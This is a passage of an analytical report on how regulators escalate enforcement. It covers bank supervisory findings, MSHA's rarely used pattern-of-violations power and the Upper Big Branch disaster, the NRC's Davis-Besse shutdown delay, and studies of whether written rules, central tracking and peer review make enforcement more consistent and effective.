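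| Measure | When examiners can use it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | For a weakness too small for a formal finding | Nothing |
| Matter requiring attention | For an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or for a violation of banking law | Correct the problem |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | For an imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm | Obey the order or pay the penalty |

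Practices that have already caused material harm also qualify for the two stronger measures, and "harm" includes a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The agencies can still bring enforcement actions on other grounds, such as a violation of law.

The rule also limits when examiners can move a weakness from one row to the next. If an examiner makes an observation about a bank's outdated procedures and the bank ignores it for three years, the examiner cannot turn it into a formal finding on that ground alone. The bank or its environment must have changed so that the weakness now meets the higher standard. Beyond keeping their normal records, examiners cannot track whether the bank acts on the observation, but they can consider the weakness when they rate the bank. A bank's failure to correct a matter requiring attention also does not by itself count as an unsafe practice.

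In August 2023 the FDIC treated the passage of time as a reason to escalate. Under the new rule, it can no longer escalate a weakness that falls below the standard for a formal finding just because time has passed, so the earlier instructions on ordinary recommendations seem unlikely to survive unchanged. There is an exception for minor violations of banking law, where the FDIC can make a formal finding at a later examination if it has told the bank to correct the violation and the bank has failed to do so.

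The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal and summarised them in the Federal Register (2026). Supporters complained that many findings had little to do with financial risk and took up more and more staff time. They argued that a published standard would make supervision more consistent and give banks a fairer chance to appeal. These are reasonable aims, and a bank with 20 trivial findings may well neglect the one that could ruin it. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year.

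Critics replied that weak policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that it may be too late to prevent serious harm once it is likely. They also worried about dangers that are improbable but severe. Outside banking, a regulator with a similar standard might be unable to call the ammonia plant's worn valve unsafe, because a major leak in any given year is still unlikely. The agencies answered that examiners can make a formal finding earlier, when harm is reasonably foreseeable but not yet likely.

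They also claimed that this earlier stage would have been enough to deal with SVB, because throughout 2022 examiners could have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates. But the Fed had begun an enforcement action by July 2022, so a finding that year would have come too late to help much. It is harder to say whether examiners could have justified their findings of 2018 and 2019, when rates were low and the problems lay mostly in models and plans. But the agencies accept that poor emergency funding arrangements can threaten the insurance fund, so Signature's early liquidity findings might have qualified.

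The agencies declined to put numbers on "likely" or "material" because, they said, nobody can predict bank failures that precisely. Two examiners could therefore still disagree about the same bank, as they could under the Fed's ten factors. But the rule, like the EPA's "compliance first" memorandum, places the burden of justification on officials who want to be tougher. An examiner must now support a formal finding with "objective facts and sound reasoning", but has no comparable duty to explain why an observation alone is enough.

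The OCC acknowledges in the Federal Register that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It thinks this is unlikely because examiners will have more time for the risks that matter most. Supervisors could test that prediction by recording the observations that banks ignore and checking, after each failure, whether the cause was among them.

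## Why do regulators sometimes not follow their own escalation rules?

The regulators of the banks that failed in 2023 had largely let examiners decide when to escalate. Congress gave US mine inspectors a power specifically for repeat offenders, but their agency went more than 32 years without using it successfully. In 2001 the NRC drafted an order to shut down a reactor for a safety inspection, then let it keep running. Official inquiries into the mine and reactor cases describe how officials avoided the harsher step and partly explain why.

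### A power that nobody used

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, inspects the country's mines. Its inspectors label a violation "significant and substantial" if it is reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. Under the Mine Act of 1977, MSHA can issue a notice to a mine that shows a pattern of these violations. After that, each time inspectors find another one, they order miners out of the affected area until the operator corrects it.

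Congress left MSHA to define a pattern of violations, and MSHA took nearly 13 years to do so. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), the 1990 rules contained two limits that the Act did not require. MSHA would count only violations that had become final, and it would warn a mine before issuing a notice. Unions opposed the first limit, and some commenters warned that operators would challenge every serious citation to gain time. For almost 17 years after that, district offices screened mines by their own methods and never issued a notice. Most district managers said they had destroyed their files under the agency's retention policy, so nobody can check whether they had good reasons for not issuing one.

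After three fatal mine accidents in early 2006, MSHA introduced a computer screening. A mine had to meet ten criteria, mostly measured over two years. For an underground mine, the published criteria included:

- at least 20 serious violations that had become final
- at least two final orders or citations of a more severe type, such as those for failing to correct a fault
- a rate of serious violations at least 25% above the national average for similar mines
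- at least 70% as many citations in the second year as in the first
- at least five final serious violations of the same standard in the latest year

Three officials tried different combinations of criteria until they got a list of mines they thought the Mine Safety and Health Administration could defend. Auditors found no supportable rationale for the list. When the auditors reran the screening on data from May 2010 without the requirement for final orders, it identified 91 mines instead of 16.

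MSHA ran the screening five times between 2007 and 2009, and the list shrank at every stage.

| Stage | Number of mines |
|---|---|
| The computer identified a potential pattern | 89 |
| MSHA sent a warning letter | 68 |
| District managers recommended a notice | 9 |
| MSHA enforced a notice | 0 |

Ten of the 21 mines that received no letter were left out because managers had capped the number of mines each office could put forward. In a memo quoted by Claims Journal (2010), the inspector general's staff had already objected to the caps, writing that MSHA had neither warned these mines nor monitored whether they improved.

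The nine recommended mines escaped for different reasons. At three, officials stopped classifying some violations as serious after the department's lawyers reviewed them. At three more, the independent commission that hears mining appeals changed the citations, in one case after MSHA had issued the notice. A senior official spared two others because of factors such as training, and the last had a new owner, who got more time.

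### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A week later, MSHA discovered that the mine should have been on its latest list. The Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010) explained that the program had failed to count final violations for which the operator had neither paid nor contested the fine and had received a first demand for payment. Upper Big Branch had eight such violations.

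The department said that the error had no effect on the disaster. Without the error, Massey would probably have received a warning letter in October 2009, with 90 days to cut its rate of serious violations by 30% or to below the industry average. The mine cut serious violations by nearly 65% between October and December anyway, so it would have met the requirement.

If the department is right, the procedure looks worse, because a mine could have met MSHA's test for improvement about three months before an explosion killed 29 people. The mine had also met the criteria in 2007 but avoided a notice by reducing its violations, according to Insurance Journal (2010). MSHA sent no letter in 2009, so the 65% fall cannot have been a response to one. The violations found at a single mine may vary a lot from quarter to quarter, in which case one good quarter is weak evidence that the mine has changed.

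Warning letters generally did help, probably. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that 61 of 65 mines (94%) that MSHA warned and monitored passed the improvement test at the next inspection, compared with three of eight mines that the caps had excluded. Eight mines is a small sample, and managers chose which mines to leave out, but the gap is large. Some of the improvement was temporary. After three inspection periods, the share of warned mines that still passed had fallen to 85%.

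### How often MSHA has used the power since

In April 2011 MSHA placed two mines on pattern-of-violations status, which it called the first such action in the history of the Mine Act. A 2013 rule removed the two limits the agency had imposed on itself, so MSHA no longer has to send a warning first or count only final orders (ISHN, *Commission decision reinstates MSHA's POV authority over Brody Mining*). Without the warning, operators can use an online calculator to check their records against the criteria.

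MSHA still issues few pattern of violations notices. It issued seven between the 2010 reforms and August 2015, according to Metroforensics' blog post *Recent Pattern of Violations reforms by MSHA led to* (2015). It issued none between 2014 and December 2022, when the Department of Labor announced one for a Morton Salt mine in Louisiana. The ninth notice since the reforms went to a Louisiana site run by Atalco Gramercy in July 2023.

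A low number could mean that mines are keeping below the thresholds, not that MSHA is still reluctant. The Department of Labor reported that serious violations fell by 15% over two years at the 200 mines that had the most, and credited the screenings. But it gave no comparison with other mines, and MSHA had also stepped up other inspections.

The notices themselves now have real consequences. By January 2025, MSHA had issued 96 withdrawal orders to Morton Salt and 106 to Atalco. To leave the programme, a mine must go 90 days without such an order or pass an inspection of the whole mine with no serious violations, which is a much harder test than a 30% reduction. Morton Salt left in April 2025, more than two years after its notice, when the Department of Labor (2025) announced that inspectors had found no serious violations that February.

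MSHA's handling of a coal mine run by Twin State Mining in West Virginia is harder to assess. Inspectors found 87 serious violations there in the year to October 2023. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Completes Second Pattern of Violations Screening for 2023* (2024) gives a rate of 9.11 per 100 inspection hours, against a national average of 2.90 for underground coal mines. Morton Salt's rate had been 11.2, against an average of 3.2 for its type of mine. Both rates were more than three times the average, but MSHA postponed Twin State's notice. Twin State's mine met the criteria again in the year to April 2024, and MSHA decided a notice was not warranted.

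MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV) Procedures Summary* allows this. A panel reviews any mitigating circumstances and reports to the Administrator, who decides. So there should be an internal record, which the old district offices often lacked. But the Department of Labor did not say what the mitigating circumstances were when it announced the decision. MSHA's patience may have been justified, since no mine met the criteria in the next screening. Still, outsiders cannot tell why Twin State deserved it and Morton Salt did not.

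### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the steel lid of a reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out and let cooling water escape. The NRC issued a bulletin to get the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

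FirstEnergy wanted to wait. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the deadline, but then agreed to let it run for another 47 days, until 16 February 2002. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, points out that inspectors had already found cracks at every other US plant of the same kind.

The NRC justified the delay in a November 2001 staff report, quoted by NIRS, which said that the extra risk of damage to the reactor core could exceed the agency's normal guidelines but would not be an "undue risk" to the public. The NRC's inspector general later found, in a passage released by the NRC (2003), that the delay was also "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy.

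When the plant finally closed for inspection, five of the 69 nozzles had cracks. In March 2002 inspectors also found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten almost all the way through the six-inch steel lid, as CBS News reported. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years.

According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, the inspector general concluded that senior officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied that the report did not mention that the risk during the extra weeks was acceptably small. He also feared that readers would think staff had knowingly accepted the corrosion, which nobody had expected.

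The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. An official from the inspector general's office told ENR, an engineering magazine, that the report was accurate but contained no claim that staff had given too much weight to money or sacrificed public safety. The report's main criticism was therefore that cost had strongly influenced the date.

Meserve may have been right about the cracks, since 47 days is a short time and no nozzle failed. But the estimate covered only the danger staff knew about. The postponed inspection was also the best way to find dangers they did not know about, and the corrosion must have been well advanced by 31 December. Officials considering a delay should therefore ask what the inspection might reveal, as well as how likely the known fault is to cause an accident in the meantime.

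In 2004 GAO concluded that the process behind the NRC's decision lacked credibility, because staff had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, borrowed guidance meant for licence changes, and did not always follow it. The NRC (2004) disagreed, saying that the technical specifications in reactor licences and its other rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations.

At Davis-Besse, the technical specifications would normally have required a shutdown once a leak through the wall of the reactor's cooling system was confirmed. A FirstEnergy executive had told the NRC in November that leaks were highly likely, according to NIRS, but nobody could confirm one without inspecting the reactor's lid. The operator could avoid triggering this requirement for as long as it could put off the inspection.

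### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the US health and agriculture departments, registers laboratories that work with pathogens such as anthrax and Ebola. If a laboratory repeatedly breaks the rules, officials can offer it a performance improvement plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it for a fine. The regulations generally let officials choose among these measures and do not specify how many violations require a suspension.

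Regulators have suspended work at prominent institutions. In April 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped Texas A&M University's work on *Brucella* bacteria after the university failed to report a worker's infection. In June the CDC extended the ban to all the dangerous pathogens the university held. In 2019 it suspended research at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems decontaminating wastewater. Both institutions later resumed work. Suspending a laboratory may be easier than closing a power plant, because officials can stop work on a single pathogen and few members of the public notice.

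It is much harder to find out what happens to ordinary repeat violators. The programme's annual reports give totals without naming laboratories, and a 2002 law exempts much of the identifying information from freedom of information requests. There is a good security reason for this, but it usually prevents outsiders from tracing a laboratory from its first violation to an improvement plan and seeing whether it was suspended when the plan failed.

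### What holds officials back

Severe sanctions tend to come with safeguards that make them harder to use. MSHA cited the "extraordinary nature" of a pattern notice to justify its warning stage and its reliance on final orders. Escalation also takes up the regulator's time. MSHA's managers introduced the caps because monitoring each mine took so much work, and the head of the agency later promised that no mine would escape again for lack of resources.

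Bad data can stop a trigger from operating even when officials are willing to act. When auditors ran a corrected version of MSHA's program on May 2010 data, it identified five coal mines that the original had missed. Operators can also withhold information. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice*, two former Massey mines avoided a warning in 2010, and MSHA then found that they had not reported or had misreported 24 injuries.

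Regulators sometimes get evidence too late to act on it. An inspector took dust samples at Upper Big Branch on 15 March 2010, but the laboratory finished its tests on 7 April, two days after the explosion. One of the eight samples it could test did not meet the rules meant to stop coal dust from spreading an explosion, and investigators later concluded that coal dust had spread this one. At Davis-Besse, GAO found that inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising their importance. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. Fewer inspections produce fewer findings, so an operator can keep a good reputation even when its plant has problems.

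Operators can put pressure on regulators by proper means. FirstEnergy openly resisted the shutdown order, and mining companies have a right to appeal. But under the 1990 rule, a violation under appeal was not counted until the case ended, and the department's lawyers reviewed the citations of mines recommended for a notice simply because a challenge was possible.

Operators can also use the criteria to avoid or delay escalation. Under the old 30% test, Morton Salt could have avoided a notice by reducing its rate from 11.2 to about 7.8, still more than twice the national average. A mine that submitted an improvement plan got an inspection deadline of 90 days from the date of the plan, while other mines got 60 days from the warning. MSHA accepted a one-page memo as a plan and did not check whether operators carried out their plans.

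The most important cause was probably that no official had to justify inaction. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General blamed a lack of leadership and priority under several administrations. If a named official had been required to explain each year why no mine deserved a notice, the department would probably have found the other problems long before 2010. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, officials made an identifiable decision that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general could investigate.

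### When officials change the label to avoid the step

Even if a regulator responds by making escalation automatic, each step still depends on how someone describes the facts, and officials who dislike the consequence may change the description.

Suppose an inspector finds loose rock above a tunnel that miners seldom use. Labelling the violation serious leads to a larger fine at most mines, but at a mine under a pattern notice it leads to an order withdrawing miners from the tunnel. An inspector who thinks this excessive can decide that an injury is unlikely and leave the label off. The tunnel then stays open, and the mine's record looks better than it should. If 90 days pass without a withdrawal order, the notice ends.

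The 2010 audit describes lawyers, rather than inspectors, prompting this kind of change. They reviewed the serious violations at mines recommended for a notice, and their advice sometimes led officials to remove the "serious" label. The lawyers reviewed these violations because a notice was likely, so mines close to the harshest step received a check that others did not, though the lawyers may only have been correcting labels that would not have survived an appeal. Researchers could test whether officials are manipulating a threshold by comparing how often officials downgrade violations at mines just short of it and at mines far below it.

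The dispute over who can remove the label has continued. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Dismisses Labor Secretary’s Bid to Scrap Citations* describes how a judge at the mining commission asked the Labor Department to explain the terms of a settlement. The department refused, claiming "unreviewable prosecutorial discretion" over decisions such as dropping the serious label. The judge rejected the settlement, the commission agreed, and a federal appeals court dismissed the department's appeal. If the department had won, it could have changed the facts behind an escalation decision without explaining why.

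Rigid criteria also cause mistakes even when everyone applies them honestly. MSHA's program automatically excluded any mine not classed as "active", although people may still do maintenance in a mine that has stopped producing. This rule excluded eight mines that met all the other criteria. Under the 70% criterion, a mine with 200 citations in the first year and 130 in the second would have been excluded, because 130 is only 65% of 200. A mine of the same size with 60 and then 45 would have remained eligible, at 75%, despite having far fewer violations.

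The inspector general's staff agreed with MSHA that experience and professional judgement, and not numbers alone, should decide which mines receive a notice. But they wanted MSHA to document every factor it used and to base its decisions on safety rather than on how many mines its staff could handle. MSHA had made a similar proposal in 1980, that finding a pattern of violations should be a documented judgement rather than a mechanical one, but withdrew it five years later.

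## Do written rules and tracking make enforcement more consistent and more effective?

By 2007 the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had written criteria, a computer screening of the country's mines and a severe sanction for repeat offenders, yet it did not successfully use the sanction until 2011. Reformers often ask for written procedures, central tracking and escalation by record together, but these are separate measures and may have different effects. Escalation by record means treating an operator more harshly because of its earlier violations, which an inspector with a good memory can do without a written rule. A written procedure tells officials how to respond to a given set of facts, and it could prescribe the same fine for a first violation as for a tenth. Central tracking puts every open violation in one record.

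Consistency, accountability, speed of correction and safety each need separate evidence, because one can improve without the others. Two inspectors may treat the same fault alike without anyone outside the agency being able to check, and operators may repair faults sooner but still have as many accidents. There is much more evidence on some of these outcomes than on others.

### Harsher treatment for repeat air polluters

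The best evidence on escalation based on a plant's record comes from the US Clean Air Act. The EPA and state agencies class each plant as in compliance, a regular violator, or a "high priority violator" if its violations are especially serious or keep recurring. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what would happen if regulators stopped treating high priority violators more harshly.

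One paper describes an oil refinery in Texas that had committed only minor violations until 2011, when someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up, a pipeline leaked benzene, and regulators made the refinery a high priority violator. In 2012 it had another small release, much like the earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large because of its high priority status. Regulators returned it to normal treatment in 2013, after it had invested twice in pollution controls.

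During the study period, the EPA had 15 written criteria for high priority status. Some were clear, such as failing to obtain a particular permit, while others required judgement, such as a "substantial" record-keeping violation. One covered chronic or recalcitrant violators. The status set explicit deadlines for both the plant and the EPA. A plant could leave it only after resolving every outstanding violation, including those too minor to have triggered the status.

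Blundell and colleagues used records on about 108,000 plants in seven highly polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The table shows averages for a single quarter.

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a large investment in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

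These averages cannot show that escalation works, because plants with worse violations would attract more inspections and larger fines anyway. The researchers therefore built a model in which a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control by comparing the cost with the fines, inspections and other burdens it can expect if it waits. They estimated these costs and burdens from plants' behavior across regions and industries with different enforcement. On average, a quarter as a high priority violator was as burdensome to a plant as a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines and inspections. Investing was as burdensome as a $480,000 fine.

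They then simulated a system that fined all violators alike and attached no extra burden to high priority status. If regulators collected the same total in fines as before, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep pollution at its original level, regulators would have to raise fines by 519%.

A 2019 draft, which gives slightly different main figures, helps explain the result. Without escalation, the share of plants in high priority status rises from 1.3% to 30.1%, but the rate of investment falls only a little. The plants that find pollution controls most expensive probably stop buying them and stay in violation for years, while other plants behave much as before.

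The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that some plants face higher costs than others. When the researchers gave every plant the same costs, ending escalation raised the damage by only about 21%, and the margin of error included no increase. The version with different costs is more realistic and fits the plants' repeated investments better. Even so, it is safer to conclude that escalation reduces pollution than to rely on any particular percentage.

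Steeper escalation would achieve little. When the researchers doubled fines for high priority violators, pollution damage fell by less than 3%. This may help reconcile the study with Shimshack and Ward's finding that an extra sanction for water pollution deters far more violations when aimed at infrequent violators. A regulator may need some escalation to stop plants from staying in violation, but beyond that, further fines may do more good when aimed at other violators.

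Escalation is also not the best policy if imposing fines is no burden to the regulator. In the model, charging violators for the full damage of their extra pollution would cut pollution by 13% compared with the existing system, but would require fines 182 times as high. Escalation's advantage is that it gets most plants to comply with few fines. That matters more to an agency that has to defend each fine in court than to one whose main fear is a single catastrophic accident.

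The study tests the effect of escalating enforcement based on a plant's record, but not the effect of writing the policy down. The simulation keeps the EPA's criteria but removes the consequences of meeting them. The model also assumes that plants know how regulators tend to respond. A written procedure might help real plants predict those responses, but a regulator with predictable habits could in principle get the same result without one.

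### How much should a written procedure leave to inspectors?

Environmental inspectors in Gujarat, in western India, were supposed to visit each plant a minimum number of times, but they concentrated on some plants and largely left others alone. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that raised inspections to the prescribed minimum at randomly chosen plants.

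The experiment succeeded by the usual administrative measures, since the chosen plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But they complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues reported in an early version of the paper that the regulator was also no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

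The extra visits probably achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. When inspectors could choose, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra visits achieved little. The regulator also knew little about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

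The experiment is a fair test of one kind of written procedure, a uniform quota for inspections. It provides little evidence about what should happen after an inspector finds a fault. A regulator could let its staff choose which plants to visit and still set a deadline for every repair they demand.

In California, nine regional water boards enforce pollution limits and use a written method to calculate fines. Staff start with the severity of the violation, then adjust for factors such as intent, ability to pay and what the violator gained. The policy allows cases with many similar facts to end differently. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) modelled how the boards dealt with 228 wastewater treatment plants and simulated two ways of limiting the boards' discretion.

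| Restriction on the boards | Average violations | Average penalties |
|---|---|---|
| All plants face the same scale of penalties | Down 6% | Up 1% |
| Each plant pays a fixed amount per violation, however many it commits | Down 6% | Up 16% |

The first restriction, a uniform penalty scale, is close to a strict written procedure. Kang and Silveira object that a scale adjusted to each plant could have achieved the same 6% fall with 2.5% less in penalties. Their more serious objection is that some plants would violate more often under the uniform scale than before, and large plants would be about 40 percentage points more likely than small ones to be among them. The total number of violations could therefore fall while compliance at the most important plants got worse.

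Kang and Silveira claim in their abstract that violations would rise where they do the most social harm, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Plants that the boards classed as a high threat to water quality were only about 8 percentage points more likely to increase their violations, and that estimate is no larger than its standard error. Much of the claim therefore depends on how the boards appeared to value compliance at different plants. If they undervalued it at some plants because of laziness or corruption, a uniform rule would look better. Kang and Silveira calculate that such failings could account for at most about half of all violations, and warn that this upper limit rests on extreme assumptions.

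The second restriction removes a form of escalation, because the boards in practice charged more per violation when a plant committed several at once. Without this practice, penalties would have to rise by 10% to keep violations at the same level. This increase is in the same direction as the one in the air pollution study, but far smaller. The result concerns violations that occur close together, since the boards did not detectably charge more when a plant had committed violations in earlier months.

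Fresno, California, removed inspectors' discretion almost entirely. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial there in which smart meters detected households that broke water conservation rules, and automated enforcement replaced in-person visits for some of them. The share of households punished rose from 0.1% to 14%, and violations fell by 17%. Raising the fines made little difference. Customer complaints rose more than elevenfold, however, and the backlash ended the scheme.

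The trial changed how violations were detected as well as how much discretion officials had, so it cannot isolate the effect of a fixed rule. Households watering their lawns also differ greatly from chemical plants. Still, the trial suggests that an automatic sanction can work and still fail politically, which is a reason to let an official stop the sanction in a hard case.

### What happened when California started tracking violations

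California law leaves some penalties to the boards' discretion but requires a fine of at least $3,000 for each serious violation, and for less serious ones if a plant commits four or more within six months. Only 42% of the nonexempt violations that occurred in 2000–2002 led to a penalty within four years.

In July 2005 the state introduced a database that recorded permits, inspections, violations and enforcement actions. Until then, plants sent in monitoring reports on paper, and staff typed them into a computer before reviewing them. A year later, the state set up an Office of Enforcement, which advised the regional boards and could bring cases itself. Violations that occurred in 2006–2011 were about twice as likely to be penalised within four years as earlier ones. The typical penalty stayed at about $3,200, so the boards were imposing the minimum penalty more often.

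Plants also complied better. Violations subject to the minimum fine fell by about a fifth, from an average of 1.39 per plant per quarter in 2002–2005 to 1.10 in 2009–2014.

This is the only evidence among these studies on central tracking, and it has several weaknesses. Kang and Silveira compare the same state before and after the reforms, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. Some plants installed better equipment, and California became much drier. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for such factors, but they had no comparison group of plants unaffected by the reforms. They also cannot separate the effect of the database from that of the new office. Officials added the older records to the database later. The paper also compares violations in 2000–2001 with those in 2009–2010, and this comparison shows a smaller rise in the share penalised, from 59%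 to 77%.

Legislators had made the fine compulsory, but in most cases the boards failed to impose it within four years. The boards' budget for water quality did not grow afterwards, so the improvement probably came from using staff time better. SVB's examiners had the opposite problem, since they could see every open finding but had no rule for when to act. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a mandatory step and a register work much better together.

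### Do inspectors treat the same fault alike?

A shared written standard does not guarantee consistent decisions. US bank supervision is a good test because state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and use the same rating scale. Because the timetable is fixed in advance, state and federal examiners should find banks in much the same condition on average over thousands of examinations.

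*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used the rotation between federal and state bank examiners to compare them. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners were more likely to raise it again. The gap was largest in ratings of management quality, which probably leave the most room for judgement.

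State examiners were more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. They were also more lenient where unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption or the hope of a job in banking as explanations for the leniency. California's water boards also had very unequal resources. In 2006–2007 one board had 109 permits for each member of its compliance and enforcement staff, and another had 539. A written procedure would not help much if one office had about five times as many permits per person as another.

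The bank study holds the rules constant and varies who applies them, so it is good evidence that common rules are not enough to make enforcement consistent. It does not test any of the three treatments, and it cannot show how much worse the disagreement would have been without common rules.

In California, differences between officials seem to have mattered less. When Kang and Silveira simulated giving every plant a regulator with the same typical priorities, the spread in penalties fell by only 11%, a change that was not statistically significant. In their model, most of the spread comes from differences in plants' compliance costs. If so, an auditor who saw different fines for similar violations would often be wrong to suspect arbitrary treatment. But Kang and Silveira assume that regulators know roughly what compliance costs at each plant and set penalties accordingly, and a regulator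 of a new technology may not know this.

The strongest experiment on consistency tested peer review rather than a new rule. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) reports randomly assigning half of the food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, to review one another's work. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week with a randomly selected colleague. The two inspectors scored the same kitchen separately and then discussed where they differed.

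The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, although they worked for the same department and used the same health code. Managers learned from these disagreements which parts of the code caused trouble, and the department used weekly sessions to develop training and guidance on those parts. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors. According to a Stanford Law School interview with Ho and the programme's manager, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

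Peer review differs from escalation by record and from central tracking, and only partly involves written procedure. The inspectors got new guidance, but they also practiced applying it and learned how their colleagues judged the same kitchen. The trial cannot show which of these mattered most. It also measured what inspectors wrote down, not whether fewer diners became ill. A licensing regulator could copy the method cheaply by having two officials independently decide how to respond to the same late repair.

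More detailed rules may even make enforcement less consistent. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) studied nursing home regulation and found that inspectors do not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. They describe a "reliability paradox", in which trying to make one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less reliable.

For example, suppose a regulator replaces a broad standard that a nursing home be comfortable and homelike with 30 precise rules on matters such as lighting, noise and pictures on the walls. Two inspectors would agree about any single rule if they both checked it, but neither has time to check all 30. If one concentrates on the lighting and the other on the noise, their overall reports could differ more than when each judged whether the home was comfortable and homelike.

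Precise rules sometimes help. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman 2017), a review of ways to improve officials' decisions, cites evidence that sentencing rules reduced differences between judges, but also that overly complex rules increased differences between officials. But unlike judges, who must apply sentencing rules to every case that comes to court, inspectors choose what to look at. Officials can also agree much more easily on whether a deadline has passed than on whether a home is comfortable. An escalation procedure with a few clear triggers should therefore make responses to known faults more consistent. It would do less to make officials consistent in deciding whether there is a fault in the first place, and regular peer review has better evidence behind it for that decision.

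### Can outsiders hold officials to account?

None of these studies measured accountability directly. A study might do so by giving outsiders a sample of case files and asking whether they could work out why the regulator waited, who made that decision, and whether the regulator treated similar operators the same way.

Some indirect evidence supports central tracking. California's database linked each penalty to the violations behind it, so Kang and Silveira could see how often the boards had failed to impose the compulsory fine. Earlier researchers on US water pollution could not observe these links, so they had to assume how long enforcement took to judge whether a violation had gone unpunished. Auditors of the chemical security programme faced a similar difficulty with its extensions.

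Until 2014, the EPA kept a "watch list" of high priority violators that had not resolved their violations promptly. The list was for internal use, but reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests and published the names. According to Blundell and colleagues, local politicians and environmental groups then seem to have put more pressure on the plants. This suggests that a register can help outsiders act even when the regulator does not, if they can obtain it.

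A register can also mislead the people who rely on it. Ho and Sherman found that measuring officials' performance and linking pay to it tends to worsen the trade-off between quantity and quality. If managers judge inspectors by the number of overdue repairs on the register, inspectors can improve the figure most easily by granting extensions or closing cases without a proper check. The register should therefore keep the original deadline visible after each extension, and someone should inspect a random sample of closed cases.

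Written reasons for waiting are harder to assess because none of these studies tested recorded deviations. The case for them rests on audits and inquiries like those into CFATS and Davis-Besse, and partly on logic, since nobody can review an explanation that an official never gave. That seems enough to justify them for accountability, but it doesn't show that having to write down reasons improves officials' decisions.

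### Do operators correct faults sooner?

At the rates in the air pollution records, a high priority violator would take about a year and a half on average to make a large investment, and a regular violator about five years. Much of this gap may be unrelated to escalation, because high priority violators tend to have worse problems, which more often need expensive equipment, and some regular violators return to compliance without a large investment.

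The model handles this problem better than the raw averages do, and it implies that escalation based on a plant's record speeds up correction, mainly among the plants that would otherwise delay longest. High priority status brings higher fines, more inspections, bad publicity and explicit deadlines all at once, and the model cannot separate their effects. A regulator that copied only the deadlines might therefore get a smaller effect.

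Investment also does not always bring a violator back into compliance. Of the high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to compliance, 26% became regular violators, and 25% remained high priority violators. A regulator should therefore keep a case open after the operator buys the equipment, and the remedy period needs to include time to check that the repair worked.

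Progress may also be less than it seems if operators who know the date of an inspection improve in time for it and relapse afterwards, as some of the mines that MSHA warned appear to have done. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and more capital, which suggests that they were facing up to their problems. But some of these changes began shortly before the examiners were due, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as window-dressing.

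For 2005 violations in California that led to a penalty by the end of 2014, the regulator took about two and a half years on average to impose the first penalty. In Harrington's model, a slow response weakens the threat behind forgiveness, and a plant that expects to wait that long for a $3,000 fine has little reason to make repairs quickly. The California reforms made a penalty within four years more likely, but Kang and Silveira do not report whether plants then repaired their equipment faster.

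None of these studies compares repair times before and after a regulator adopted a written escalation procedure. The data would be easy to collect, since a tracking register would contain every date. So far, the evidence that escalation speeds up correction is fairly good, the evidence for central tracking is suggestive, and there is almost no evidence for written procedure alone.

### Are there fewer accidents?

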